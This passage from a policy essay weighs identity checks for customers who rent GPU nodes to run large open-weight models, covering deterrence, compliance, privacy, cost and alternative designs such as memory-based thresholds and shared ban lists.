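- **Verification:** confirming who customers are and whether their workloads match what they declared.
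- **Enforcement:** limiting or cutting off customers who break the rules.

Airlines already do something similar for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let certain people board.

The paper proposes extending identity checks to US companies that develop the most advanced models, since a dangerous model could also come from inside the country. It also covers running models at large scale, where a cloud company might, for example, refuse to run a model that lacked a required licence.

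But the paper targets workloads that cost "tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more", while a month of eight B300s costs about $52,000. It proposes waiving the rules for smaller customers and says that individuals are not the target. It declines to assess the Department of Commerce's much broader proposal to identify all foreign customers, but notes that critics consider that proposal ineffective and bad for privacy.

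More recent proposals have similar targets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would stop cloud companies from renting unverified customers enough computing power to train frontier models, as part of a system that could pause AI development. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) calls for KYC checks to stop Chinese organisations from renting restricted chips. It cites Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia chips through AWS. This became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

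Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the case for using cloud companies as intermediaries applies to inference as well as training, because the same companies supply computing for both. But nobody has worked out how identity checks would operate when customers send huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of booking a cluster for months.

### Why a training threshold misses a single node

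*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing to the government twice a year, using this formula:

> operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so a node of eight running at full speed performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ an hour. The node would need about 3.5 million hours, or 400 years, to reach the threshold. At 34% of full speed, the utilisation that *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes for training, it would need nearly 1,200 years.

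A company training a frontier model reaches the threshold by using far more chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that such a company would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Renting them at RunPod's prices would cost around $570 million.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a running total of GPU-hours doesn't show how large a machine someone rented. Four hours on eight H200s is 32 GPU-hours, so a threshold low enough to catch that use would also catch anyone who used a single H200 for 32 hours, even though a single H200 can't run the largest models.

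### The argument for checking inference rentals

A case for checking people who run finished models needs roughly these premises:

1. Some renters would do serious harm with the largest open-weight models.
2. Identifying renters would deter some of them or help investigators trace them.
3. Platforms can tell which renters to check.
4. Enough of the market would comply that renters couldn't easily avoid the checks.
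5. The costs to privacy, small companies and research are acceptable.

A rule that covered every renter wouldn't need platforms to choose whom to check, but it would cost more and intrude on more people.

### Would some renters do serious harm?

Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but Ansari finds that controls outside the model, such as a platform's power to close an account, can remain. When someone runs a modified model on a rented node, the platform may be the only company able to intervene.

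Some harmful uses also need a lot of computing power. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of searching code for vulnerabilities, where a model can do better with more computing power. An attacker whose home computer generates five tokens a second would have good reason to rent a node.

Luo (2026), writing about "grey-zone operations" (hostile acts short of war), argues that governments should not rely solely on liability after the damage is done. The same reasoning applies to an individual who plans a mass poisoning and could not pay compensation.

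The best objection is that nobody knows how often people rent GPUs to cause harm. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and web-hosting companies, complained in its comments on the Department of Commerce's proposal that the government had no reliable data on which rented services criminals used or how much harm resulted. Even a full count of harmful rentals would overstate what checks could prevent, because some of those renters could have done the same harm with a smaller model at home.

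The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also points out that a criminal can buy a cheap used computer and connect to public Wi-Fi. This is a good argument against checking everyone who rents a small web server, but a computer like that can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The case for identity checks is therefore stronger for GPU rentals that can run the largest models than for most of the services the proposal covered.

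Some companies that object to restrictions on open-weight models might accept rules aimed at misuse. Anthropic and Nvidia both oppose blanket bans on these models and want regulators to focus on specific risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Identity checks on renters would leave the weights free to download. But checking everyone who rents a large machine is not very specific, because a translation company would face the same check as someone planning a poisoning.

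Some renters would probably do serious harm. Without even a rough idea of how many there are, it is hard to say how much expense and intrusion would be justified to stop them.

### Would a verified name deter or trace anyone?

A renter's verified name can help investigators if they start with evidence that leads to the platform. If someone attacks a hospital's network from a rented machine, investigators can trace the machine's internet address to the platform and then to the account. The name could then identify the attacker, or at least whoever opened the account. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites this kind of tracing as one of its main reasons for keeping records.

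If someone privately asks a model on a rented GPU how to make a poison and then uses the poison, nothing at the crime scene points to the rental. The police would probably find the rental only after identifying a suspect, by searching the suspect's computer or bank records. The platform's records might then help prove that the suspect used the machine, but an identity check at sign-up would have added little because the police would already know the suspect's name.

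Deterrence is harder to assess. Banks have the longest experience with KYC, and Egan and Heim describe how slowly it began to work. US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Customers also adapted. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. It shows that some customers were worried enough about the reports to change how they moved their money. None of this shows whether the rules reduced the crimes that produced the money.

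In 2023 a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks on foreign cloud customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. It expected criminals to buy stolen identities or use providers outside the US. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition relies heavily on this conclusion. But the committee said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies comparing the possible approaches, so its conclusion is an expert judgement.

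That judgement is most convincing for professional criminals and foreign intelligence services. An angry teenager is less likely to know where to buy a stolen passport or how to pass a liveness check. Ansari similarly finds that current methods of overseeing inference work only against users of low to medium ability, and only when the company running the model cooperates. Unskilled people would also gain the most from a capable model's help, since experts need it less, so a check that stopped only amateurs could still be worth having.

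### Can platforms tell whom to check?

Training thresholds work because almost all customers, Egan and Heim expect, will use either far less computing than the threshold or clearly more. Orders above the threshold also usually involve a sales team, so the cloud company knows about the customer in advance.

Harmful inference does not stand out from harmless inference by the amount of computing it uses. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* expresses doubt that misuse would take enough extra computing for a cloud company to notice. To the company, someone searching software for flaws to exploit could look just like a start-up running a coding assistant. Platforms can measure a good deal about a workload from outside, though not what the renter wants the answers for. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition therefore goes too far when it says that providers "do not have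 the means to monitor customer workloads".

Even if the rules required checks only on foreigners, platforms would still have to establish who is American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that fines of up to $250,000 per violation would push platforms to demand documents from everyone.

It is better to choose which customers to check by the hardware they rent. A platform always knows how many GPUs a customer has rented and how much memory those GPUs have, so it can easily tell who is able to run a very large model. Nearly all of these customers will have good reasons for renting such a machine, but checking them is tolerable if the only consequence is a request for ID.

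### Would enough of the market comply?

Very few companies can supply 60,000 linked GPUs, so a rule about training could work if a few large firms cooperated. Egan and Heim name five companies with some of the most advanced computing, including Microsoft and Google, and Microsoft has publicly supported KYC checks. But someone who wants to run a finished model needs only eight GPUs, and only has to find one operator, among hundreds, that doesn't ask for ID.

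Cloud policy researchers and the cloud industry both expect customers to move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others or go to another country. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that rules in one country alone would push high-risk projects to places with less oversight. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition adds that many honest customers would leave too, because they value privacy or want lower prices.

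Identity checks could even make investigations harder by driving renters to platforms in countries that don't cooperate with the US. US police may get nothing from those platforms, whereas they can subpoena RunPod's records, even if those contain only an email address and a card payment.

Banks face the same problem, but governments have spent decades building institutions to deal with it, and GPU rental has nothing comparable. The Group of Seven countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write common standards. It publishes a list of countries that don't apply them properly and calls on its members to take extra care with customers from those countries. Through a separate network, 166 national units share financial intelligence.

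*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a "club approach", in which the US and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that oversee their cloud companies. Like the November 2026 export rule, the approach would put less pressure on data centre operators that don't want more chips.

Many operators already have H100s, and eight of them are enough to run Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits. Well-funded groups can also buy their own hardware. This is therefore the weakest premise in the argument for checking renters who run inference. Checks at the largest platforms would still inconvenience people who act on impulse, but anyone willing to spend an afternoon looking for another operator could probably avoid them.

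### Are the costs acceptable?

The Department of Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks reported that each know-your-customer (KYC) review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

These figures cover different kinds of checks. Most banks in the same survey completed between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had at least 500 full-time employees working on them. That is at most about eight reviews per employee each month, so the survey must mainly cover complicated business clients, whose reviews take far more work than checking an individual's passport.

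The cost could still be high for a company with many small customers. At $39 each, checking the million developers RunPod claims to have would cost about $39 million, roughly a third of its annual revenue. Checking only customers who rent whole nodes would cost much less.

A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that setting up identity checks would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million. The coalition's members would have to pay for the checks, so it has an interest in high estimates. Latitude.sh already offers new customers a document check through Stripe, and MicroDC, a small company, requires one from every customer. Basic identity checks therefore seem affordable. Verifying who owns a company is much harder, because ownership records are often private and can change after the customer signs up.

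Besides the expense, identity checks would require platforms to store copies of passports, which hackers would want to steal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also warns that companies might pay for compliance by cutting back on the specialists who look for fraud and attacks. Platforms could then notice less of what their customers do, even though they would know their names.

Supporters of KYC reply that it isn't surveillance. Issues in Science and Technology argues that the government would see who the customers were but not the contents of their work, and that banks already collect similar information. But banks also examine their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones, and a platform that did the same would have to look at what people were running.

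Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, writes that the US Constitution probably allows the government to require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used. Forcing them to open customers' data for the government could be an unconstitutional search, especially if the customers had encrypted it. Making companies write software to break that encryption could violate their freedom of speech, because courts can treat code as speech. By this reasoning, a rule that covered only names and usage records would be much safer in court than one that required platforms to search containers.

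Requiring identity checks can do harm even if it is legal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition notes that people living under repressive governments depend on private access to internet services, and that others "may simply not like being watched". A dissident who uses a rented model to translate leaked documents would have good reason to avoid a platform that keeps a copy of their passport. Ansari adds that privacy problems are worse for inference than for training, because individual questions reveal far more about a person than a training run does.

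Most academic researchers could easily pass an identity check, and their universities could vouch for them. The burden would fall mainly on independent researchers, people without widely accepted documents, and anyone who studies dangerous capabilities and worries about ending up on a government list. For most of them, a one-time ID check is a fairly small burden, much smaller than having to justify each experiment would be.

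### Narrower designs

Some of these objections apply only to particular designs of identity check. Each design in the table makes one premise easier to defend, but each mainly burdens a different group.

| Design | Premise it helps | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| ID check for machines with a lot of GPU memory | Platforms can tell whom to check | Start-ups and researchers who rent whole nodes |
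| ID check above a spending limit | The costs are acceptable, because small customers are exempt | Steady users of cheap machines |
| Records opened only on legal request | The costs to privacy are acceptable | Platforms that store and protect the records |
| Shared lists of banned customers | Enough of the market would comply | Customers banned by mistake |
| Reports of suspected misuse | Identification helps investigators | People with unusual but lawful projects |

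A platform could ask for ID only when someone rents a machine with GPU memory above a set limit. A limit of 1,000 GB would cover nodes of eight H200s, B200s or B300s. It would exempt nodes of eight H100s, which have 640 GB and can run DeepSeek-R1 or Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits. A limit of 500 GB would cover those nodes too, and also machines with just two B300s.

A memory limit is harder to evade by splitting work among several accounts than a limit on total computing. A customer can divide a long training project this way, but a model responds quickly only if all its weights sit in closely linked GPUs. To stay under the memory limit, a customer would have to use a smaller or more heavily quantised model. The main weakness is that smaller models keep improving, so a limit that covers the most capable open-weight models today may miss equally capable ones in a year or two.

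A spending limit is simpler but less accurate. Suppose a platform asks for ID once a customer spends $1,000 in a month. At RunPod's prices, someone could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight B300s for almost 14 hours, or three long evenings, before being asked. A student who left a single H100 running would be asked in under ten days, even though one H100 doesn't have enough memory for a very large model.

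An hourly spending threshold would work better. RunPod could require ID from anyone spending more than, say, $35 an hour, just under the price of eight H100s, though it would have to adjust the threshold as prices changed.

Platforms could verify renters but show the records to the government only when the law requires it. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a similar approach for detailed usage records, with companies reporting a customer only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would greatly reduce routine surveillance while still giving investigators a lead.

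It would not protect the records from thieves, or from a government that makes legal requests too easily. A platform could reduce the risk of theft by leaving the identity documents with a specialist identity company and keeping only a reference number. The dissident with the leaked documents might still not trust the platform, and could reasonably choose another.

Platforms could warn each other about customers they have banned. Egan and Heim recommend that cloud companies share information to catch customers who spread their work among several providers. They suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. The same technique could work for a shared ban list.

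Competition law may be an obstacle to a shared list, because it restricts what rival companies can tell each other. US regulators have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to break the law, so a list limited to serious misuse might be acceptable. The list would work only if platforms verified renters' names.

The main danger of a shared ban list is mistakes. A renter whom RunPod suspends over a billing error can now go to Vast.ai, but with a shared list, the same error could shut that person out of most of the market. Platforms should therefore record why they banned someone, leave out bans for unpaid bills or cryptocurrency mining, and give people a way to appeal.

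**Reports of suspected misuse.** Banks must tell the government about suspicious transactions, and platforms could have a similar duty. This would give investigators a reason to look at an account before a crime took place, which a verified name alone can't do. But if the law punished platforms for missing a dangerous customer and not for reporting a harmless one, they would probably report anything that looked odd. Security researchers who run models with their refusals removed would be among the first affected. Lu also warns that requiring companies to make subjective judgements about their customers raises free-speech problems that reporting simple usage figures does not.

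A model API provider could carry out the duty more easily than a GPU rental platform. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes an automated system that would keep and inspect particular logs only after a very accurate filter had found signs of misuse. A model API provider already handles every prompt, so it could run such a filter. A rental platform would have to look inside the renter's container to do the same on a self-hosted node.
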